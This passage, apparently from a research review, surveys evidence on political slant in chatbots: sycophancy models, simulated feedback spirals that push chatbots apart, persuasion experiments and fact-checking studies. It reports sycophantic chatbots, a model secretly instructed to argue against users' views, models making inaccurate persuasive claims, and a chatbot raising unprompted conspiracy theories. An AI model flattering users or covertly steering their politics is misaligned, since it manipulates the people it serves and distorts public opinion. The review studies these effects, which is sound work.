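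Owners can also introduce slant for their own reasons. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2010 finding that American newspapers' slant followed readers' preferences and that ownership explained little of the variation. Elon Musk's repeated changes to Grok suggest that owners may matter more for chatbots, at least for now. In theory, competition usually weakens an owner's influence, because customers who want accurate information can switch to a less slanted rival. This holds even if the rival's owner has the same politics, since that owner can gain the whole audience by slanting slightly less.

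*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends competition for a different reason: models that lean in different directions can offset one another's biases. But it warns that competition for market share alone would not ensure that models serve the public's many needs and values, and it calls for users to have a say in how companies run their models.

### When a reputation for accuracy restrains slant

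A company that wants to be trusted has a reason to get facts right, but only if its customers can tell when it does. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models readers who want the truth but do not know how accurate a newspaper is. These readers reasonably think better of a newspaper whose reports match what they already believe, because an accurate source should usually confirm a belief that is probably true. A newspaper can therefore build a reputation for accuracy by slanting its reports towards its readers' beliefs.

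A simple version of the theory in the survey by Gentzkow and colleagues shows how strongly a newspaper can be tempted to report what its readers already believe. Suppose readers are 80% sure that a policy works, and the newspaper's evidence is right 70% of the time. If nobody can check, the newspaper does best by reporting success about 47% of the time when its evidence points to failure. If its evidence is right 90% of the time, that figure falls to about 23%. Newspapers with more reliable evidence slant less because they have less need to imitate a reliable source.

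The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and it disappears when they are certain to. Weather forecasts and election results are therefore less prone to slant than claims about whether a government's spending boosted the economy. Competition also reduces slant, because readers can compare independent reports.

Gentzkow and Shapiro are more optimistic about competition than Mullainathan and Shleifer, because Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that readers want accuracy rather than confirmation. Both theories could apply to the same chatbot. A company risks embarrassment if its chatbot gives the wrong unemployment rate, but users are unlikely to notice if it leaves out an argument for the death penalty. This would fit the evidence that mainstream chatbots differ more in emphasis than in checkable facts. Even if AI companies have to compete on accuracy, as some of their defenders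 argue, this would do little to stop their chatbots from selecting facts and arguments that favour one side.

How people check answers also matters. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a company that advertises its model's strong results on, say, mathematics to a user who wants legal advice. The company wants the model to seem equally reliable on both. A reliable model has good evidence and will often depart from what the user expected, so a weaker model can imitate it by giving bolder answers than its evidence justifies. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating in this way, which is the opposite of sycophancy because it moves answers away from what users expect.

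In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, a weaker model does better by moving some answers towards the user's beliefs if users accept the answers they expected and check surprising ones much more often. Sycophancy can then arise even if users do not enjoy agreement at all. Cheng and Reshidi have no data on how people check answers, but liberals and conservatives both seem likely to look more closely at unwelcome political answers. If they do, each side gives companies a reason to agree with it.

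### Do customers reward more agreement?

Customers may not want chatbots that agree with them more than today's do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Some discussed each decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker.

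Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as users want. This would be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that users trust sycophantic chatbots more than less agreeable ones, since people can enjoy some agreement without wanting more. However, few of the decisions in the experiment were about partisan politics, and people may want more agreement about immigration than about investments.

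Training for approval can also have unintended effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to compete for audiences in settings such as sales, elections and social media. The models' behaviour became less aligned with the researchers' standards, even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval could face the same problem, although answering a voter's question is a different task from writing a campaign message.

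Cheng and Reshidi report that OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, and that the company partly blamed giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can therefore change a commercial chatbot noticeably, but the company can also detect the change and reverse it.

### Training copies of one model on opposite audiences

If people choose between services and each service learns from its own users, the services may end up with separate audiences even if nobody planned it. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) shows mathematically that, for a broad class of learning rules, the only stable outcomes are those in which each group of users uses a single service. Such specialisation can serve people better than one service trained for everybody. For example, separate spam filters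 for doctors and bankers might each make fewer mistakes. With political information, however, specialisation might leave people with less in common even if they are all satisfied with the service they use.

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether political feedback could start such a process in language models. They fear a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which people with different politics choose different chatbots, companies train each chatbot on its own audience's feedback, and the growing differences make people's choices even more political.

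The researchers simulated user feedback using Pew surveys that recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered multiple-choice questions. They chose the 500 questions on which the parties differed most and had a model write eight answers to each. Of these, simulated Democrats preferred the answer whose survey option was most popular with real Democrats and rejected the one whose option was least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same using real Republicans' responses. Each question had 50 simulated users.

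The researchers then used these preferences as feedback to train two copies of the model. For one copy, 90% of the simulated users were Democrats, and for the other, 90% were Republicans. Finally, they asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagreed, without mentioning the user's politics. They repeated the whole procedure five times with each of three models.

The two copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the new questions for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained mainly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, the chance of this result for a given model would be 1 in 32.

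Some of the differences could still be random, because the researchers did not train two copies of these models on the same audience for comparison. Gentler training also made the differences much smaller. Copies of Qwen then differed on only 3.1% of the questions, and copies of Mistral on 3.8%.

The differences extended to subjects that the simulated users had never rated. The researchers removed all the training questions on one broad subject, such as economic policy, then tested the copies on that subject alone. Averaged over four subjects, the Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with differently worded instructions. Qwen seems to have learned which political opinions go together. The results for the other two models were weaker and less consistent, and Mistral's partisan differences carried over mainly to economic policy and welfare.

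These experiments make divergence look easier than it would be in practice. The larger partisan gap in the human choice experiment implies that real audiences would be split roughly 60–40. At that split, the average political lean of the feedback would be only a quarter as strong as at 90–10. Real Democrats also disagree with one another, whereas every simulated Democrat ranked the answers by their popularity within the party. The models were also small by commercial standards, and the multiple-choice test has the same weaknesses as political quizzes.

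### What pooling the feedback does

Companies could weaken the spiral by mixing feedback from different audiences before using it. In a small test with an even smaller Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population. The share of questions on which the copies differed fell from 31.9% when no feedback was replaced to 16.9% when half was and 3.8% when all was. Both copies then had the same kind of audience, so the 3.8% roughly indicates how much copies differ by chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact percentages may not hold in other tests.

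The same test shows why counting different answers can exaggerate the political distance between chatbots. Törnberg and colleagues also measured each answer's popularity among Democrats minus its popularity among Republicans. Without pooling, this margin differed between the copies by an average of only 5.7 percentage points. Even on the questions where they disagreed, the average was about 18 points. Many disagreements must have been between options with similar partisan support or gone in the unexpected direction.

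A company that trains one model for customers from both parties automatically pools their feedback. ChatGPT was about equally popular with Republicans and Democrats in the EMI survey, so its users' ratings should not pull it strongly towards either party. The spiral is a greater risk for smaller products with one-sided audiences, such as Arya.

Pooling feedback within each company would not help if the companies had different audiences. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, but expect companies to resist because their data are valuable and they want their products to stand out. Somebody would also have to decide whose preferences count in the shared pool and when to protect a minority's views. And chatbots trained on the same feedback would offer less variety, so people who consult several would learn less from comparing them.

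A company could also respond to a divided audience by having one model answer each side differently. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. Mistral's separately trained copies had differed the least, and Qwen's the most. This pattern fits the idea that personalisation can replace separate chatbots, although one run per model is weak evidence.

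### The rules of the simulation

A training experiment shows the effect of one batch of feedback, but the spiral requires many rounds of choosing and retraining. Törnberg and colleagues simulated these rounds with 5,000 users and four chatbots, each placed on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Most users were scattered around −0.4 or +0.4, while the chatbots started close to 0.

In every round, each user chooses a chatbot. The probability of choosing a particular one is proportional to

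exp(−α|x − z|)

Here x is the user's position, z is the chatbot's position and |x − z| is the distance between them. The number α (alpha) measures how much users care about that distance. If α is 0, users choose between chatbots at random. With two chatbots at −0.1 and +0.1, a user at +0.4 picks the closer one 55% of the time if α is 1 and 69% if α is 4.

The chatbots then move according to the rule

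z(t+1) = z(t) + η(f(t) − z(t)) − λz(t)

A chatbot's position in round t is z(t), and its position in the next round is z(t+1). The average feedback from the users who have just chosen it, f(t), equals their average position plus random noise. Each round, the chatbot moves a fraction η (eta) of the distance to its audience. The strength of the pull back to 0 is λ (lambda), which represents a company's efforts to keep its model near a neutral baseline.

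For example, suppose a chatbot is at 0.10, its users average 0.30, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. The users pull it to the right by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010, and the company pulls it back by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. Its next position is 0.109.

With these values of η and λ, and with α at 4, small differences between the chatbots grew over 100 rounds. The chatbots nearly always kept their initial left-to-right order as they moved apart, although no company had chosen a political position. When the researchers randomly reassigned the feedback among the chatbots, or gave all four the same feedback, most of the divergence disappeared. A stronger pull towards 0 also reduced it. The chatbots moved further apart when users tended, out of habit, to return to the one they had used before.

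### When small differences grow

A simpler market, not part of the study, shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose it has only two chatbots, at −z and +z, and two equal-sized groups of users, at −0.4 and +0.4. The chatbots start closer to the middle than the users are, and the feedback contains no noise.

For a user at +0.4, the chatbot on the right is closer by 2z. Under the choice rule, this user picks it with probability

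p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2αz))

By symmetry, a share p of the right-hand chatbot's audience comes from the right and 1 − p comes from the left. Its average feedback is therefore

f = 0.4p − 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4(2p − 1) = 0.4·tanh(αz)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as αz grows. For small values, tanh(αz) is almost the same as αz, so the feedback is about 0.4αz. Putting this into the update rule gives

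z(t+1) ≈ z(t) × (1 + 0.4ηα − η − λ)

The distance between the chatbots grows only if the number in brackets is greater than 1, which means that

α > (η + λ) / (0.4η)

With η at 0.05, a small difference between the chatbots grows only if α exceeds 3 when λ is 0.01, or 5 when λ is 0.05. If α is 4 and λ is 0.01, the difference grows by about 2% a round at first. The chatbots eventually settle near −0.26 and +0.26, where about 89% of users choose the one on their own side. If α is 2 instead, the difference shrinks by about 2% a round until the chatbots are practically identical.

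Under the formula, a company's training choices also change the tipping point. Törnberg and colleagues used their training experiments to estimate η at 0.017 to 0.019 for gentle training and 0.038 to 0.070 for stronger training. With λ at 0.01, an η of 0.018 raises the tipping point to about 3.9, while an η of 0.07 lowers it to about 2.9. A more polarised public would also lower it. If the two groups of users were at −0.8 and +0.8, with η back at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, α would have to exceed only 1.5.

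### What people's choices imply

The human choice experiment gives a rough estimate of α. The gap between the parties' choices was larger in the paid task. It could exist because people care a lot about a small political difference between chatbots or a little about a large one, so Törnberg and colleagues calculated α under two assumptions about how far apart the chatbots seemed to users. The table compares their estimates with the tipping points in the simplified market, with η at 0.05.

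| Gap between the parties' choices | Assumed positions of the two chatbots | Implied α | Weak pull to neutral (α must exceed 3) | Strong pull to neutral (α must exceed 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.3 points | −0.10 and +0.10 | 1.03 | Differences shrink | Differences shrink |
| 10.3 points | −0.05 and +0.05 | 2.07 | Differences shrink | Differences shrink |
| 19.9 points | −0.10 and +0.10 | 2.02 | Differences shrink | Differences shrink |
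| 19.9 points | −0.05 and +0.05 | 4.03 | Differences grow | Differences shrink |

Differences grow in only one of the table's eight combinations, but that does not mean the chance of a spiral is one in eight, because nobody has measured how far apart the chatbots seemed to the participants, and nobody outside the companies knows how strongly they hold their models to a neutral position. Törnberg and colleagues' full simulation also produced plausible cases on both sides of the tipping point. They used an α of 4 for their main results, near the top of the estimated range, so those results show what a spiral would look like if one occurred.

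The estimates of α may also be too high, because they attribute the whole gap to the chatbots' political positions. Some Republicans may choose Grok because they like Musk, and they might stay with it even if its answers moved to the left. This loyalty would keep the audiences separate, so feedback could still push the chatbots apart. But this kind of sorting would not increase as the answers diverged, as it must for the spiral to feed itself.

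The simulation also leaves out quality, price and convenience. Its rounds do not correspond to weeks or years, so growth of 2% a round is not a forecast of how quickly real chatbots would diverge.

It is hard to identify a spiral from the histories of real chatbots. Timoneda found that Grok stopped accommodating liberals on abortion. Feedback from a Republican-leaning audience could explain the change, but so could a decision by xAI. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which users' ratings went into each update, and companies disclose little about this.

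Törnberg and colleagues have not shown that people notice the differences their training produced, or that people prefer the copy trained on their own party's feedback. This would be easier to test, and they propose letting people choose between the two copies without knowing which is which. If Democrats and Republicans chose each copy in the same proportions, differences of that size could not sustain the spiral.

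## Do people take on the views of the chatbot they use?

A chatbot instructed to argue for a position often moves people towards it. In experiments, one such conversation usually shifts opinions by a few points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by ten or more. A chatbot that merely leans one way has a much weaker effect, if any. In an eight-week study, people given a covertly slanted chatbot hardly changed their views, partly because they seldom discussed the subject it was slanted on.

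### An early experiment with three versions of one model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats complete two tasks with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Each person talked with a liberal, a conservative or a neutral version, without knowing there were different versions. The researchers created the liberal and conservative versions with instructions that included which side to take on each topic.

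In the first task, participants learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is legally harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Most used the model like a search engine, and 81% of their opening questions asked what the subject was. Participants' views shifted towards the model's even when it opposed their own party. Democrats who talked with the conservative version came to favour conservative causes more than Democrats who talked with the neutral one did. But only five of the eight comparisons with the neutral version showed a reliable difference. The liberal version did not increase support for liberal causes more than the neutral version did, probably because the neutral version also moved both parties in that direction.

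In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by an average of 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. The versions used similar rhetorical techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness.

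These people had little reason to hold firm opinions about covenant marriage or an imaginary city's budget, and the researchers measured the effects immediately. Later experiments used familiar issues, newer models and far more participants.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

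Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have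 persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make more mistakes when they produce many claims quickly.

This matters for fragmentation because today's mainstream chatbots differ more in emphasis than in checkable facts. If rival organisations trained their chatbots to persuade people, the chatbots might start to differ on the facts too.

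Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive conversations. On interactive conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues' result is stronger because they had far more participants and so could detect smaller differences.

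Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the typical shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In this study too, the chatbots made inaccurate claims, especially when they supported right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

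The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Unlike people who have agreed to listen in a paid experiment, voters can close an advertisement or a chatbot.

### Slant without instructions to persuade

The slanted chatbots described so far were all told to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ordinary lean is enough to change users' views. They first had 43 models vote on bills from Congress and cases from the Supreme Court, and answer survey questions that 60,000 voters had answered. They conclude that models can look moderate on average because strong positions on different topics cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative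 one on policing.

The survey results support this conclusion only weakly. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's, so most of the strong views leaned the same way. The models' votes on bills were more mixed, but bill descriptions rarely make clear which side is conservative, so the models may not have recognised it.

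A model's overall score can still be a poor guide to how it might influence someone on a particular subject. So for their experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues picked the most liberal and most conservative models on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed a proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a model. The researchers told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic.

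Models told to argue moved people towards their side by 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved naturally, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). For the natural models, the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful, though an effect of about one point would still fit the data. The average effect over all the conversations was 3.5 points, and it came from the models told to argue.

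The researchers selected the natural models by their answers to survey questions, but a model that picks "support" on a survey may present both sides when someone asks about the subject. The left lean that many tests have found in mainstream chatbots may therefore have little effect on opinions in a short conversation. An owner who tells a chatbot to argue for something, as xAI has at times done with Grok on particular subjects, could have more influence than the chatbot's average score suggests.

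### When users suspect bias

Political leaders increasingly accuse chatbots of working for the other side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such accusations make chatbots less persuasive. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic claim they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view in three rounds of messages.

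Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training text was skewed against their own party. A stronger warning added true details about Sam Altman's donations and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). Agreement with the false claim fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger warning. A general warning that AI can be biased, which named no party, reduced persuasion less than the partisan warnings did.

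People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Fisher and colleagues found that the 54% of people who noticed the model's slant changed their views about as much as those who did not. But noticing was not randomly assigned, and people who paid closer attention may have been both better at spotting slant and more exposed to the arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned their warnings at random, so their finding that suspicion weakens persuasion is the better evidence.

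The ChatGPT study suggests that an openly partisan chatbot would persuade mostly its own side, mainly because most people on the other side would never use it. Distrust during the conversation would matter much less, since a Democrat who did use a Republican chatbot might still move nearly three quarters as far as with a trusted one. Even that figure may be too high, because ChatGPT was defending a consensus among economists, and people might resist a party's talking points more.

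The experiments conflict on whether people move further towards their own side or towards the other one. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, people moved less when a model argued against their party. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and their pilot study had found the opposite, so the result needs repeating. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.4 for everyone, but people who already agreed had less room to move.

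Unlike an openly partisan chatbot, a popular chatbot with an unnoticed slant could reach users of both parties and shift opinion as a whole without fragmenting it.

### How long the effects last

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. The effect on feelings about the other party may fade faster, since most of the warmth produced by one five-minute chat was gone within a week in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026).

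But people return to their chatbots, so new conversations could renew the effect before it wears off. As a simple example, assume every conversation moves someone by the same amount, and the effect fades at a constant rate that leaves 40% after a month. With one conversation a month, the total would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one a week, about 81% of the effect would remain by the next conversation, and the total would level off at about five times the effect of a single conversation.

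The weekly figure is almost certainly too high, because the tenth conversation about the same policy offers few new arguments. Real effects may also fade quickly at first and then stop fading. Finding out whether influence builds up would require following users of a slanted chatbot over time.

### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2026. The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need,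 whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
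| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on a basic income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the one-point shift in the hypothetical vote was not significant. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

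The chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app to prompt more discussion of it. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

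The small effect is not fully explained by how rarely the argument came up. Among people who received it because they were in the covert group, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention of basic income in a chat about rent probably has less effect than several minutes of argument focused on it. However, even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the effects of frequent political conversations add up.

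Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would risk losing more customers.

The experiment probably applies more to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT than to one that people choose for its politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 6% touched on politics or social issues. Someone who installs Arya for its politics is likely to raise such subjects more often, and its answers don't have to be subtle. The covert chatbot also argued against its users' beliefs, which a chatbot chosen for its values would mostly support. None of these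 experiments followed people who had picked a like-minded chatbot and used it for months.

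## Do chatbots leave people better informed?

People who research a political subject with a chatbot usually learn something true, and about as much as they would from a search engine. Even a chatbot slanted towards a party other than the user's own can correct a false belief. But people also accept wrong answers, and a chatbot's accuracy depends partly on which websites it can read.

### Chatbots compared with web search

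The most direct comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) began by surveying 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Of the chatbot users, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote, or as many as 13% of eligible voters. As in the American surveys, the result depended on the wording of the question. When asked where they had found political information in the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

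The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,147 people, who rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person researched two of these subjects, picked at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated all the statements again. Their ratings on the other two subjects showed how much their answers would have changed without any research.

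Doing research strengthened people's belief in the true statements and weakened their belief in the false ones. On average, people agreed with true statements about one point more than with false ones on a seven-point scale, and the study's estimates imply that doing research widened this gap by very roughly 0.4 points. The gain was almost the same with chatbots as with search engines. Chatbot users finished a little sooner, taking 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

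These results do not prove that chatbots and search engines inform people equally well. In the units of the statistical model, research added 0.26 to the gap, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. But the plausible values for that difference ranged from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have taught people anywhere from about a third less to half more than search engines did. To show that the two are equivalent, the whole range would have to fit inside a band of differences too small to matter, and it was wider than that band.

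Doing research also moved people's opinions slightly towards progressive views, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. Without the search group, this shift would have looked like an effect of left-leaning chatbots.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to what people learned, but opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have moved some people towards the truth and others away from it. The sycophantic version may likewise have confirmed some people's correct beliefs and other people's mistakes. Hackenburg's larger British experiments, which measured movement towards the side the chatbot argued for, found substantial persuasion. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test strongly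 partisan models or the newer chatbots that search the web.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) came closer to measuring whether people learn about more viewpoints. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or making students wear school uniforms. Participants then researched it with a chatbot or a search engine and listed arguments again. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how critically they explained their own position, though the researchers had expected chatbot users to do less well on both. The strength of people's existing opinions and their willingness to admit that they might be wrong seemed to matter more than the tool.

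With only about a hundred people using each tool, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 participants in total. In those experiments, people who learned from a language model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. This may be partly because people learn by comparing pages, which a summary saves them from doing.

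If chatbots and search engines teach people equally well, people learn no more by switching from one to the other. Chatbots would then broaden public opinion only if people asked them questions they would otherwise not have looked into at all. That seems plausible, because asking a follow-up question takes less effort than opening another five pages. But these experiments could not test it, because the researchers told everyone to do some research.

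### Fact-checks from the other side

People who sort into left-wing and right-wing chatbots could still end up with the same facts if both kinds of chatbot report facts accurately. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, Jiangen He, Benjamin Horne and Dorit Nevo tested this with 705 Americans. They built two fact-checking bots from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The left-leaning bot was told to convey left-wing principles and drew on outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, while the right-leaning bot was told to convey right-wing principles and drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite one or two fact-checking sites, such as Snopes, whenever they could.

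Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a left-leaning or right-leaning bot about each headline and rated their trust again. In the first experiment, 412 people used each bot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot after seeing examples of its news sources. Most liberals and conservatives picked the like-minded bot, and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning one.

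Both bots labelled most headlines correctly. The left-leaning bot was right on 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones. The right-leaning bot was right on 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. Even if they never mislabelled the same headline, the two bots must have given the same verdict on at least two thirds of the headlines, and probably on many more. The table shows how much trust changed after each kind of verdict, in points on the five-point scale.

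| Bot's verdict | True headlines, assigned bots | True headlines, chosen bot | False headlines, assigned bots | False headlines, chosen bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a bot correctly called a headline false, people trusted the headline less, and the distance they perceived between the bot's politics and their own made no detectable difference. That distance mattered only for true headlines that favoured the other side. For example, if a conservative reads a true story that makes Democrats look good, confirmation from a bot that seems far to the left raises trust less than confirmation from one that seems more moderate. This result comes from the first experiment; the second could hardly test it because most people had picked a bot close to their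 own views. People in the second experiment were, however, more reluctant to stop believing false headlines that favoured their own side.

This is good evidence that people will accept facts from a chatbot with opposing politics, at least when they have agreed to use it. But these bots had no famous owner, and on X, people's reactions to a fact-check split by party when they knew it came from Grok.

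### When the chatbot is wrong

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. To raise average trust in true headlines, a bot in the first experiment would have had to judge more than 51% of them correctly, leaving aside inconclusive verdicts (0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96)). To lower average trust in false headlines, it would have had to judge only more than about 37% correctly, because calling a false headline true raised trust less than calling it false lowered it. Both bots were well above these thresholds, but not every chatbot is. He, Horne and Nevo describe an earlier study by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT, without live web search, labelled true headlines as true only 15% of the time. Its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

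The table may overstate how much participants' beliefs changed. They gave both ratings in a session of about 20 minutes, and some may have given a different second rating only because the bot had just told them the answer.

The rule about fact-checking sites probably matters a great deal. It gave the two bots a shared source, and He, Horne and Nevo say it helped the bots reach correct verdicts. The experiment therefore shows how well a slanted chatbot can inform people when its owner lets it consult independent fact-checkers. If the owner excluded them, the chatbot might make more mistakes, and those mistakes might favour one side.

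Experiments on conspiracy theories also show that a chatbot's effect depends on what its owner wants it to do. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in such theories. In a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, cited in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". This makes Arya, which often raised conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned, a more serious concern than its small audience suggests.

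### How accurate are ordinary chatbots?

Commercial chatbots are fairly good at debunking foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots, all with web access, debunked the false story about three quarters of the time.

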